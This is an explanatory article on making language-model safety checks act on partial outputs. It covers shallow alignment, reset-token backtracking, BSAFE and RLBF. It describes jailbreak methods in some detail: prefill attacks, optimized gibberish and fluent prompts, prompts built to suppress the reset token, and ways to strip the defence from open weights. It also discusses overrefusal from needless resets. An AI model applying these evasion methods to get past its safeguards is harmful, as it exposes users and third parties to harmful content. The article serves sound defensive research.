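# Should generative models check their own partial outputs rather than only the request?

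## Judging the request and judging the answer as it is written

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. To guard against harmful text, its developers can have the model judge the request and decline before it writes anything, which is a request-level refusal. Developers can also have the answer checked while the model is writing it, so that it can be stopped, restarted or have a passage removed. Safety training has mostly focused on refusing requests. The argument for also checking the answer starts with how these models write.

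They write one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model takes in the request and everything it has written so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and draws one. The token joins the text and the next step begins. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the company that makes the Claude models, puts the work behind each word at billions of computations. For a request x and an answer made of tokens y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

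P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Every factor after the first depends on tokens the model has already generated. What comes next therefore depends on both the request and the partial output, meaning the part of the answer written so far.

A model learns to refuse late in its training. It first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model will answer most harmful requests, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example answers, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the second model and trains directly on pairs of answers in which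 one is marked as better. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) argues that this kind of training only shifts probability among abilities the model already has, so the model can still write harmful text but does so less often. The paper extends findings from studies of reasoning to safety, but measurements of refusals also support this conclusion.

### Why the first few tokens settle most refusals

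*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained ("aligned") versions of two small open models, Llama 2 and Gemma, with their base versions on 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. The aligned models' refusals usually began with the same few words. Llama 2 opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

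They then supplied openings like these to the base models, which had no safety training. Without a supplied opening, base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For Gemma, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. In ordinary prose, an apology like that is seldom followed by the thing it declines, and a base model has already learned this pattern. Safety training could therefore make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening of its answers.

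To find out whether it had done so, Qi and colleagues paired each instruction with a harmful answer and ran both versions of a model through that answer token by token. At each position k they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of predictions:

D(k) = Σ P_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × log [ P_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and D(k) is zero when the two models give every token the same probability. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after them, so once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted its continuation much as the base model did. The paper's term for this is shallow safety alignment. The product formula shows how training can suppress a harmful answer by changing only its first token. If training pushes that token's probability to zero,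 the probability of the whole answer is also zero, even if every later factor stays at one.

Earlier researchers had noticed that fine-tuning mainly affects the start of a model's text. The 2024 paper linked this pattern to a group of related safety failures. It was one of three Outstanding Papers at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

Qi and colleagues got their most direct evidence from a prefill test, in which the experimenter supplies a harmful beginning of the answer and the model must notice and stop. The test measures the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that end in a harmful answer. They ran it on the aligned Llama 2 model before and after applying their own remedy.

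| Harmful tokens supplied | Attack success rate, original model | Attack success rate, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The remedy was more fine-tuning, on 256 sets of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the model learned to refuse straight after the request. The other half, it received between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to write the refusal from there. The training also included ordinary instructions with the model's own original answers, to keep it useful. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The attack success rate on the same 330 instructions also fell, from 36.5% to 18.4% for adversarially optimized prompts and from 54.9% to 11.3% for altered sampling settings.

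The retrained model also diverged from the base model much further into a harmful answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of the paper, caution that KL divergence shows that two models differ but not which is safer. The evidence for safety therefore has to come from the attack success rates, which cover at most 40 supplied tokens, so it is unclear how well the remedy works when the harmful beginning is much longer. Further fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the protection. Prateek Mittal, one of the researchers, said in Princeton University's *Why it's so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* that deeper alignment is necessary but not sufficient for robust defences.

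Qi and colleagues attribute the shallowness of safety training to its data. People who write example answers do not write ones that begin harmfully and then refuse, and in reinforcement learning a model that already opens with refusals almost never produces a harmful beginning for the training to penalize. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) add that a model tends to continue in the direction its first tokens set. They measured the probability that two base Llama models gave to each next token in refusals and in harmful answers. In both kinds of text, it rose steeply after the first positions and stayed high. Where the base model can already complete a refusal, training has little left to correct. The measured probabilities, around 0.5, are well below the near-certainty in their theorem, and Lyu, Cai and colleagues present the data as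 soft support for it.

Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion by proof. Let h(t) be the expected harm of the finished answer, given its first t tokens. Young shows that the training signal at position t equals the covariance between h(t) and the score function, the direction of parameter change that makes the chosen token more likely. Once the choice of token can no longer change h(t), the covariance is zero, so tokens after that point provide no training signal. Young calls this point the harm horizon. If the first few tokens determine whether the model refuses or complies, the horizon lies within them, and more training of the same kind will not move it.

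The proof depends on the horizon, the point in an answer where harm is decided. An answer that starts innocently and turns harmful in the middle has a later horizon, and training can act there if it includes such answers. For other answers, Young proposes a penalty for failing to turn back after a supplied harmful beginning, which gives a theoretical basis for Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. Past the horizon, the penalty raises the log-odds of a turn towards refusal at position t by μγᵗ⁻¹, where μ sets the penalty's strength and γ, at most 1, discounts later positions. If γ is below 1, the protection weakens as the harmful beginning gets longer.

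The problem persists in newer models. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found a divergence of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at late ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and a 47.5% attack success rate in a prefill test of only four tokens. Penalizing, at every step, the tokens that the base model favoured more than the aligned one cut that rate to 0.2%, but it requires running both models. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) reports that the latest open-weight models still have this weakness.

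Training can affect tokens later in an answer, though. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, its staged method raised the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0. If the logarithms are natural, a typical harmful token went from about 27 to about 8,000 times less likely than in the unaligned model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow. Its method instead has the model write an assessment of the conversation and commit to a verdict before replying. Overwriting the verdict made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the new verdict.

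### Who judges, when, and what follows

Suppose a user writes that an elderly aunt has become forgetful, and asks how to look after her online banking without worrying her. The answer begins with sound advice about registering as her representative at the bank and setting up spending alerts. Halfway through, the advice on not worrying her becomes advice on keeping the bank's messages from her, and then on moving her money unnoticed. A system that judges only the request could prevent this only by refusing the question, which would make it useless to the many honest carers who ask it.

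A check on the partial output could catch the turn. Such checks differ first in what does the judging. In a self-check, the model that wrote the text also judges it. It can pause to write a verdict on the draft, which could identify the passage about the bank's messages as the problem. A self-check can also use the model's internal states, the numbers it computes to produce each token. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those numbers, would give a low score during the advice on alerts and, if it works, a higher one at the turn, but it wouldn't explain the score. An external monitor is a separate model or classifier that judges another model's output. It doesn't necessarily have the same blind spots as the model that wrote the text, but somebody has to build it and pay to run it.

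The timing of the checks matters as much. A check at every token can detect the turn earliest but has the least text to judge it by, and words like "you can transfer" are harmless in most banking advice. A check every hundred tokens has more context, but if the turn comes just after one check, the model can write almost a hundred tokens before the next. A check at the end has the whole answer, but if the service displays text as the model produces it, the nephew or niece will already have read it. If the service holds the text back until the check is done, every user has to wait.

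When the check finds a problem, the system can halt, reset or backtrack. Halting leaves the user with the good advice and perhaps the first words of the bad advice. Resetting discards the whole answer, including the good advice, and starts again. One way to build this is to train the model to use a special reset token. Backtracking removes only the most recent part and continues from there, so the answer could keep its first half and go on to describe the bank's own arrangements for carers. This requires the check to detect that the answer turned bad and to locate where.

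Anthropic's developer documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, describes classifiers already in commercial use that can interrupt Claude 4 and later models in the middle of an answer. The developer receives the text so far and a code for the reason, and must remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the conversation, before continuing. The page lists these interruptions separately from failed input checks, which return an error, and from refusals the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text.

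The recovery training of Qi and colleagues does not fit neatly into this scheme. Their retrained model breaks off a harmful partial output, as a halting self-check would, but it does not judge the output in a separate step. Engineers therefore cannot read the result of the check, adjust its threshold or switch it off.

### What the measures count

An attack success rate depends on what the scorer counts as harmful. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the 5s, so their figures leave out milder harm. *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (2026) objects to all yes-or-no scoring, because a refusal that still reveals 30% of the harmful information counts the same as a complete refusal. The objection applies especially to checks on partial outputs, which may stop an answer after it has already revealed something harmful.

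Prefill tests are also limited because the tested model may not have written the text it is given. In the 2024 experiment, a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without its safeguards wrote the harmful beginnings that Llama 2 was given to continue. A model might stop partway through another model's harmful text but miss a fault in its own. On-policy tests, which use text the tested model has just produced, are closer to how a self-check is used in deployment.

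The opposite error is overrefusal, which means refusing harmless requests or cutting off harmless answers. It is measured by the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases that the system stops. Frequent checking tends to raise this rate. If each check of a harmless answer had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 20 checks would stop about 2% of such answers and 500 checks about 39%. The real figure would be lower because successive checks of one text are far from independent, but a threshold that suits a single check at the end can produce far too many false alarms when applied at every token.

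### Four premises

The case for checking partial outputs rests on four premises, and it is weaker wherever one of them doesn't hold. The easiest to accept is that a request often doesn't show that the answer will be harmful, either because the user conceals the purpose or because, as in the example of the aunt, the problem arises only in the writing. *SafeThinker* (2026) is designed for this. A gateway sorts requests into high, low and uncertain risk and refuses the high-risk ones at once, while a second safeguard works during generation to catch harmful requests that the gateway wrongly cleared.

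Checking the answer also works only if the harm shows in it. Advice on how to move an aunt's money unnoticed is plainly harmful, but an accurate explanation of how online transfers work is as useful to a thief as to a carer, and even a close reading of it can't reveal which of them asked. The same problem arises when someone splits a harmful project into innocent questions over several days.

Another claim is that recognizing harm is easier than avoiding it, because a judge can read words already written, while a writer has to choose each one before knowing where the sentence will end. However, a self-check runs on the same model, so a request disguised well enough to mislead the writer may also mislead the judge. Research on models' internal states gives the original claim some support. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports that researchers have found models can encode harm and refusal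 separately, and that one group splits refusal itself into recognition and execution. A model could therefore recognize harm and still comply.

In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they answer. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token. In several poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning to a level typical of well-aligned models, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Disabling about 3% of the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between positions, brought attack success rates below 10%. A check that read the earlier score could have used a signal that did not carry through to the answer. However, the probe's training data contrasted harmful requests with ordinary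 chat, so the probe may partly track the subject of the conversation. The finding also shows only that some models recognize harmful requests without refusing them, not that recognition is generally the easier task.

Finally, the check has to recognise the problem in time. ht0324's review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, an Anthropic study of the inner workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a case in which the model did not identify the subject of a disguised request until it had written the word that revealed it. Even then, the model's tendency to finish a grammatical sentence delayed the refusal. This is a single case reported second-hand, but it supports checking the output and shows how late the evidence can arrive. The time available depends on the answer. In the aunt's case, the check has to act between the first mention of the bank's messages and the first instruction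 that would work, which may be no more than a sentence or two.

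## A reset token that discards an unsafe draft

A language model normally cannot take back a token, so a harmful beginning tends to lead to a harmful continuation. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) add a reset token to the model's vocabulary and train the model to write it when its draft has become unsafe. The service running the model then deletes everything up to and including the reset token, and the user receives only what comes after it.

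Researchers from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University presented the work at ICLR 2025. They call the method backtracking, although it is a reset, since the model discards the whole draft and starts again. They hypothesize that a model can judge safety more easily once it has written part of the answer than from the request alone.

### Earlier ways of taking words back

The idea of an undo token came from work on fluency. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of choosing a wrong token at each step. Its chance of writing 100 tokens without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After the first mistake, it must continue a text unlike those it learned from, which makes further mistakes more likely. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) gave models a backspace action that deletes the previous token, and used a training objective that penalizes straying from natural text more heavily than conventional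 training does. Their models did better than conventionally trained ones at text generation and arithmetic.

A model can use that backspace any number of times, so Cundy and Ermon had to treat writing as a Markov decision process, a chain of states and actions in which the text can shrink as well as grow. Zhang and colleagues assume at most one reset per answer, so they can use standard SFT and DPO.

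In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied a similar idea to school mathematics. They inserted false starts into the worked solutions in a model's training data and followed each one with a token that cancels it. On one set of hard problems, accuracy rose from 78% to 94% when the chance of a false start at each step was 50%.

Their other experiments give some idea of how much an undo token can help. A simple probe of the model's internal states identified with 99% accuracy whether a step was ready to be computed, but it detected only about 60% of the model's actual mistakes. Rewriting the last sentence whenever a detector found an error improved accuracy on the hardest problems by only about two percentage points. Light fine-tuning also failed to teach error correction to a model first trained on error-free solutions.

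That last result may not count against adding a reset token late in training, because a model that resets has to recognize an unsafe draft and then write something safe, often a refusal, rather than find the right step in a calculation. Even base models can complete a refusal once it has begun.

Meanwhile, safety researchers had been training models to abandon a harmful answer partway through without deleting what they had already written. In *Course-Correction*, Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) tested ten open models on 500 harmful requests. They prefilled each response with 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful answer, sampled 20 continuations each time, and counted how many abandoned the answer within 32 tokens. On average, Llama 3 8B did so in 96% of continuations and Qwen2 7B in 85%, but the much larger Qwen2 72B did so in only 18%.

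Xu and colleagues then ranked six answers to each of 50,000 requests, producing 750,000 preference pairs for DPO. The six were one answer that was safe throughout, four that turned back progressively later, and one that never turned back. Training on the pairs raised Llama 2's average rate of turning back from 62% to 83%. Attack success rates fell by 32 and 25 percentage points for two kinds of adversarial prompt, but by only 2 points for each of two others. In *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained models to refuse at any point in an answer, as Qi and colleagues did with their recovery examples. All these methods leave the harmful beginning in the answer, where the user can read it.

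### Teaching the model when to reset

Zhang and colleagues start from ordinary safety data, in which each request x comes with a safe answer y⁺ and an unsafe one y⁻. Developers usually discard the unsafe answer before SFT, because imitating it would make the model less safe. Here its beginning, prefix(y⁻), becomes the draft that the model must learn to abandon. The model's parameters θ are adjusted to minimize this loss:

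L(θ) = −E[ log p_θ(RESET ⊕ y⁺ | x ⊕ prefix(y⁻)) ] − E[ log p_θ(y⁺ | x) ]

The symbol ⊕ joins two pieces of text, and E is an average over the training examples. The first term trains the model to produce the reset token and then the safe answer after an unsafe beginning. The second term is standard SFT on the safe answer.

The unsafe prefix appears only to the right of the vertical bar, so the model receives it as input and isn't trained to produce it. If it were on the left, the loss would also contain −log p_θ(prefix(y⁻) | x), and minimizing that term would make the model more likely to begin unsafely. Whenever the model then failed to reset, the user would get the harmful answer.

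Ye and colleagues found this precaution unnecessary in mathematics. Their models learned from the false starts too, yet seldom made such mistakes when solving problems. But those models were trained from scratch on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, whereas Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned existing models on a small set of real safety data. An uncorrected harmful instruction also matters more than an uncorrected wrong sum. Zhang and colleagues report no experiment that includes the unsafe beginning in the loss, so the size of the precaution's effect is unknown.

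The researchers also had to choose where to cut off the unsafe answer. A cut after two or three words may leave nothing recognizably unsafe, while a late cut teaches the model to waste tokens before it resets. They therefore tried random cuts until Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, judged the text before the cut unsafe.

The second stage is DPO, with two kinds of pair. The sign ≻ means that the answer on the left is the better one:

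prefix(y⁻) ⊕ RESET ⊕ y⁺ ≻ y⁻

y⁺ ≻ prefix(y⁺) ⊕ RESET ⊕ y⁻

The first pair rewards the model for abandoning an unsafe draft instead of finishing it. The second penalizes it for abandoning a safe draft and writing an unsafe answer. DPO learns from such pairs by minimizing

−log σ( β [ log (p_θ(y_w | x) / p_ref(y_w | x)) − log (p_θ(y_l | x) / p_ref(y_l | x)) ] )

where y_w is the better answer, y_l the worse one, p_ref the model as it stood before this stage, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that controls how far the model may move from p_ref. The two answers in each pair begin with the same words, so the probabilities of those words cancel in the subtraction. DPO therefore doesn't directly reward the unsafe beginning either. All of the training signal falls on what the model does next.

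The second pair may not discourage needless resets. Its worse answer contains both a needless reset and an unsafe ending, so training can satisfy the preference just by making the unsafe ending less likely. A stricter pair would rank y⁺ above a needless reset followed by another safe answer. Zhang and colleagues mention this option but, for simplicity, did not try it.

The reset token is also relevant to Young's harm horizon, the point in an answer past which training has no signal. Because the token can delete the draft, it can still change the outcome late in an answer, so training has a signal there.

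When the model resets, the discarded draft stays in its context while it writes the replacement. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing the draft may help the model write a safer response. The service shows the user only the text after the last reset, though the model rarely resets more than once.

### Fewer unsafe answers

Zhang and colleagues used the base versions of two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B and Meta's Llama-3-8B, because the chat versions had already been through safety training on private data, which would have made the effect of their method hard to isolate. They trained on 12,260 pairs of general conversation and only 1,367 safety pairs because an even mix had made the models much less helpful in early trials without making them meaningfully safer. For comparison, they trained baseline models on the same data without the reset token.

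They then tested all the models on 1,033 prompts from four public safety sets, with each model choosing the most probable token at every step. Llama Guard 2, which they had also used to help build the training data, labelled each answer safe or unsafe. They measured helpfulness on a 10-point scale with MT-Bench, a set of conversations on subjects such as writing and mathematics.

| Model and training | Unsafe answers | Answers with a reset | MT-Bench score |
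|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, baseline SFT | 10.6% | – | 5.05 |
| Gemma, reset SFT | 9.0% | 2.4% | 4.88 |
| Gemma, baseline SFT and DPO | 10.8% | – | 5.20 |
| Gemma, reset SFT and DPO | 6.1% | 60.6% | 4.96 |
| Llama, baseline SFT | 5.3% | – | 6.67 |
| Llama, reset SFT | 4.8% | 0.2% | 6.82 |
| Llama, baseline SFT and DPO | 5.2% | – | 6.68 |
| Llama, reset SFT and DPO | 1.5% | 49.9% | 7.12 |

SFT alone did little because the models hardly ever used the token. After DPO, they used it on at least half the prompts, and the share of unsafe answers fell from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma and from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama (from about 54 answers to about 15).

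Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that Llama's rate of unsafe responses fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, making the model four times safer. But no Llama baseline in their results is as high as 6.1%, which matches the result for Gemma with resets. They kept the figure in the ICLR version. Compared with the baseline that had the same two stages of training, the model is about three and a half times safer.

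Gemma's gains were uneven. Its unsafe answers fell from 17.6% to 6.7% on StrongREJECT, the second-largest of the four sets, but rose from 5% to 8% on the 100 prompts of SimpleSafetyTests. Llama improved on all four sets. On MT-Bench, used to measure helpfulness, Gemma's score fell by 0.24 points and Llama's rose by 0.44. Zhang and colleagues conclude that resets do not reduce helpfulness, which is fair for Llama but less certain for Gemma.

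The advantage grew when the models sampled tokens at random according to their probabilities, as deployed models often do. With one random sample per prompt, the baseline's rate of unsafe answers rose to 25.2% for Gemma and 14.4% for Llama, compared with 7.6% and 2.8% for the models with resets. Even choosing the safer of two baseline answers gave worse results than taking one answer from a model with resets. One plausible reason is that an unlucky first word can commit the baseline to a harmful answer, while a model with a reset token may still recover.

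A malicious user can also ask repeatedly and keep the worst answer. Over ten samples per prompt, the baseline Llama gave at least one unsafe answer to 66% of the prompts, compared with 16% for the version with resets. Gemma's rates were over 80% without resets and 39% with them. If every prompt had the same independent 2.8% chance of an unsafe answer each time, Llama with resets would have failed on about 25% of prompts within ten samples. The observed 16% suggests that the failures cluster on certain prompts. Zhang and colleagues still consider these rates far from what users would expect of a safe model.

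### False alarms and delay

The models reset on 50% and 61% of prompts, far more often than their baselines gave unsafe answers to the same prompts (5.2% and 10.8%). Llama reset on about 515 prompts, while its baseline gave about 54 unsafe answers. If Llama's drafts were unsafe about as often as the baseline's answers, some nine in ten of those resets were unnecessary. This estimate is rough because Zhang and colleagues do not report how many drafts were unsafe at the moment of the reset. A model that has learned to recover may also start unsafe drafts more often than one that hasn't.

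The researchers acknowledge the false alarms and give an example. When asked for a tutorial on spreading fake news, Llama wrote a refusal, then reset and wrote another refusal. In a second example, which they count as a correct reset, the discarded draft only suggested that the user write the tutorial instead. The model also sometimes failed to reset when it should have. When asked for a threatening message from a film director to an actor, it wrote the threats. One might expect the false alarms, since none of the preference pairs penalizes a needless reset that ends in a safe answer.

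A false alarm on a harmful request matters little to the user, because the final answer should be a refusal anyway. On a harmless request, it could lead to overrefusal if a refusal replaces a good answer. Zhang and colleagues found that their models almost never reset on tests unrelated to safety, and that resets had almost no effect on the speed of generation in ordinary conversations. But most ordinary conversations are easy to recognize as harmless, and the researchers report no results on a benchmark of harder cases, requests that sound dangerous but aren't. *J-Anchor* (2026), on a later defence against prefill tests, shows that results on sets of such requests can vary widely, since the defended Llama 3.1 8B refused 7.6% of the harmless requests in one set and 23.3% in another.

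Even a well-timed reset can discard useful text, as in the example of the forgetful aunt. To avoid this, Sel (2025) proposes in *Backtracking for Safety* that the model return to a safe point within the answer instead of always starting over.

Resets also take time. On the safety prompts, the Llama model with resets took about one second longer on average to produce the first token of the final answer. Throughput, the number of useful tokens generated per second, fell by about 12%. Zhang and colleagues measured both on a single H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI.

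The one-second figure depends on knowing in advance which tokens the model will keep. But when the first words of a draft appear, nobody can tell whether the model will delete them. To keep every draft hidden, the service would have to hold back the answer until the model had finished, which could take much more than a second for a long answer.

Operators can make resets rarer without retraining by adding a negative bias to the reset token's logit, which is its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. Adding a bias b multiplies the token's odds by eᵇ, so a bias of −5 divides them by about 148. This lowers a reset probability of 50% to less than 1%, but lowers one of 99.9% only to about 87%. A moderate bias therefore mostly removes resets that were not already nearly certain.

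With a bias of −5 on the reset token, the Llama model recovered most of the lost speed and stayed about as safe as before. With a bias of −20, which divides the odds of a reset by nearly 500 million, it gave roughly twice as many unsafe answers as it did without a bias. That would still be only around 3%, compared with 5.2% for the baseline. Since a bias this strong should block nearly all resets, some of the improvement may come from how preference training changed the model's ordinary answers rather than from the resets.

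### Tests against deliberate attacks

The training data contained no adversarial prompts, so attacks test whether the model also resets in situations it was not trained on. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker has the model's weights and knows about the reset token, but is trying to get harmful text from a service that controls the token. The attacker therefore cannot put the token in a prompt or lower its probability.

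The researchers ran a prefill test and three tests with automatically optimized prompts. One kind looks like gibberish, another reads as fluent text, and the third is optimized both to obtain a harmful answer and to keep the model from resetting. For the gibberish and fluent prompts, they used a random sample of 200 requests to limit the computation needed. The table gives attack success rates for models trained with both SFT and DPO, with reset rates in brackets.

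| Test | Gemma, baseline | Gemma with resets | Llama, baseline | Llama with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 50.4% | 11.6% (92.7%) | 85.0% | 2.6% (98.9%) |
| Fluent prompts | 82.0% | 60.0% (23.5%) | 84.0% | 37.0% (84.5%) |
| Gibberish prompts | 77.0% | 32.0% (53.0%) | 62.5% | 16.5% (69.0%) |
| Prompts aimed at the reset token | 82.0% | 27.5% (34.5%) | 73.0% | 21.0% (36.5%) |

The prefill results are the best, which makes sense because the test closely resembles the training. For comparison, attacks on the undefended open models in *J-Anchor* succeeded 54.1% to 89.0% of the time with a fixed opening and 83.0% to 94.0% with a longer one. Zhang and colleagues do not break down their results by the length of the supplied text, so it is unclear how well the model still resets when it is deep into a harmful answer.

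DPO was again the training stage that mattered most. After SFT alone, resets cut the prefill rates to 22.7% for Gemma and 25.2% for Llama. They helped little against optimized prompts, where the models reset in at most 7% of cases. Under the prompts aimed at the reset token, the SFT models with resets did slightly worse than their baselines.

The fluent prompts exposed a different weakness, as Llama sometimes wrote a harmful answer even after resetting. It reset in 84.5% of these cases, yet 37.0% of the attacks succeeded. Even if every answer in the 15.5% of cases without a reset was harmful, the model must have reset and then written a harmful answer in at least 21.5% of cases. On the ordinary safety prompts, answers after a reset were almost always safe. The malicious prompt stays in the context after a reset and can mislead the model again.

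Zhang and colleagues point out that a service could replace whatever follows a reset with a standard refusal. For Llama, this would have limited the success of the fluent prompts to 15.5%. But it would also turn the frequent needless resets into refusals, so they would matter much more.

An attack aimed at the reset token is the most relevant test of a defence that attackers know about. The attacker has to prevent a reset at every position in the answer, not just at the start, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the defence hard to defeat. They gave the attack's search about four times the usual computing budget, and it still succeeded in only 27.5% of cases against Gemma and 21.0% against Llama. In at least 42.5% of cases, the attack kept Llama from resetting but failed to obtain a harmful answer.

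Attackers may be able to exceed these rates. The fluent prompts succeeded more often than the aimed ones against both models, even though they weren't designed with the reset token in mind. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such prompts differed too much from the training data for the model to detect the danger. They did not test fluent prompts that were also aimed at the reset token, which could well succeed more often than either kind alone.

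The protection also depends on who runs the model. Someone who runs it on their own computer can read the draft before the reset, block the token, or fine-tune the model to stop using it. For an openly released model, the reset token therefore does much more to protect users of a hosted service than to prevent misuse of the weights.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that all the models they tested, including those with resets, are far from adequately robust to adversarial prompts. They propose treating the reset as a classification problem and training it on attacks, as researchers do to harden other classifiers. They are also cautious about using resets to correct false statements or faulty reasoning, which may be much harder for a model to recognize in its own draft than a plainly unsafe answer.

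## Removing only the faulty passage and writing on

A reset suits a harmful request, because no part of the draft is worth keeping, but it is wasteful when a model writes several pages of correct code and then adds one offensive comment. Sel, Li and colleagues (2025) give this example in *BSAFE* (backtracking for safety) and propose that the model go back only as far as the comment, replace it and continue. The team, at Google and Virginia Tech, has since extended the method with reinforcement learning.

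Discarding a whole draft over one bad sentence wastes more writing as answers get longer. Suppose each page of a ten-page answer has an independent 5% chance of containing one bad sentence, so that about 60% of drafts are clean. If a filter rejects finished answers and requests new ones, the model writes about 17 pages on average to deliver ten. If the model instead restarts from page one as soon as it finishes a faulty page, it writes about 13. If it replaces only the bad sentence, it writes ten pages and rarely more than a sentence or two extra.

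Sel and colleagues also point out that many such sentences have nothing to do with the user's intentions. A model may write something sexist in reply to an innocent question because of the random choice of tokens. Refusing would not help a user who asked for nothing wrong.

### Marking a passage and rewriting it

When a BSAFE model has broken a policy, such as the one on toxicity, it produces the backtrack token for that policy. It then copies the faulty passage word for word to mark what should be removed, produces a replace token, writes a safe version and continues. Because each policy has its own token, an operator can use a logit bias, as with the reset token, to make backtracking for that policy more or less frequent. A medical researcher could switch off the token for medical information and keep the others.

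As in the reset method, the training loss excludes the first occurrence of the violation. The model does learn to copy the violating passage, but only after a backtrack token.

For training data, the researchers had Google's Gemma 2 27B write 128,000 questions and answers. The answers begin well, then turn harmful at least once, and each harmful passage comes with a safe replacement. The researchers mixed in ordinary instructions and mathematics problems so that the model would not predict a fault in every answer.

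They then ran a prefill test with 100 answers that start helpfully and move into a toxic passage. Gemini 2.0 judged the continuations. The attack success rate on Gemma 2 9B was 52% for the ordinary instruction-tuned model, 45% for one with reset training and 9% for BSAFE. In a prefill test on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful requests, BSAFE cut the attack success rates of four small models from 61–77% to 5–6.3%.

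The comparison with resets favours BSAFE, because the 100 test answers have the same form as its training data. The researchers credit the reset method they used to Qi and colleagues, whose recovery examples all start from harmful requests and end in refusals. Those examples don't train a model to remove a toxic remark from a useful answer.

BSAFE's tokens also help with a weakness that Qi and colleagues left open, since further fine-tuning on harmful data can undo safety training. For each token yₜ of the new training text, Sel and colleagues maximize

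α × Σ π_ref(b) log π_θ(b) + (1 − α) × log π_θ(yₜ)

where the sum runs over the backtrack tokens b, π_ref is the original BSAFE model and π_θ the model in training. If the original gives the backtrack tokens a combined probability above 1%, α is 1 and the new model has to match those probabilities. Everywhere else α is 0 and the model learns from the new text as usual.

The researchers fine-tuned a BSAFE model on 100 harmful examples in this way. Prefill attacks on HEx-PHI then succeeded 7.7% of the time, compared with 80.3% when the training protected only the first few tokens. Only the party running the fine-tuning can apply this safeguard, so it suits a company that offers fine-tuning as a service but does not protect weights that anyone can download.

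### Deleting part of a streamed answer

Copying the faulty passage is slow. If the passage is 60 tokens long, the model has to write those 60 again, plus two special tokens, before the user gets anything new. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) replaces the copy with a number. The model writes a category token for the kind of violation, then a token that means "backtrack by X tokens", so the same correction takes two extra tokens instead of 62. The team presented this method, RLBF, at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference.

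The shorter command requires the model to count. If X is too small, the command leaves the first words of the violation in place, and if X is too large, it also deletes acceptable words. Copying the passage avoids this risk.

The model keeps writing from left to right, and the service doesn't rewind the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that let a model continue a text without rereading it. A separate program removes the last X tokens before the command from the output and joins the remaining text to what the model writes after the command. As after a reset, the deleted words remain in the model's context and can still influence what it writes.

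If the service displays text as the model produces it, the user might see the violation before it disappears. Sel and colleagues therefore propose a small buffer that holds back the most recent tokens. Suppose that, in the answer about the forgetful aunt, the model writes 60 tokens on keeping the bank's messages from her before it backtracks. An 80-token buffer would keep the whole passage off the screen, while a 40-token buffer would let the user see about 20 tokens before they vanish. At 50 tokens a second, the larger buffer delays the text by 1.6 seconds.

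The buffer has to hold both the violation and whatever the model writes before detecting it. The command removes the last X tokens, so a model that detects the problem three sentences later must delete those three sentences too, even if they were good. To hide every deletion, a service needs a buffer as long as the longest deletion, which for some answers means holding back nearly all of the text.

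### Training data made from good answers

BSAFE's training data damaged the models' ordinary answers. Sel and colleagues trained an instruction-tuned model on BSAFE-style data and compared it with a standard one on LMSYS, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Gemini 2.0 preferred the BSAFE-style model in 28.2% of comparisons and the standard model in 71.8%.

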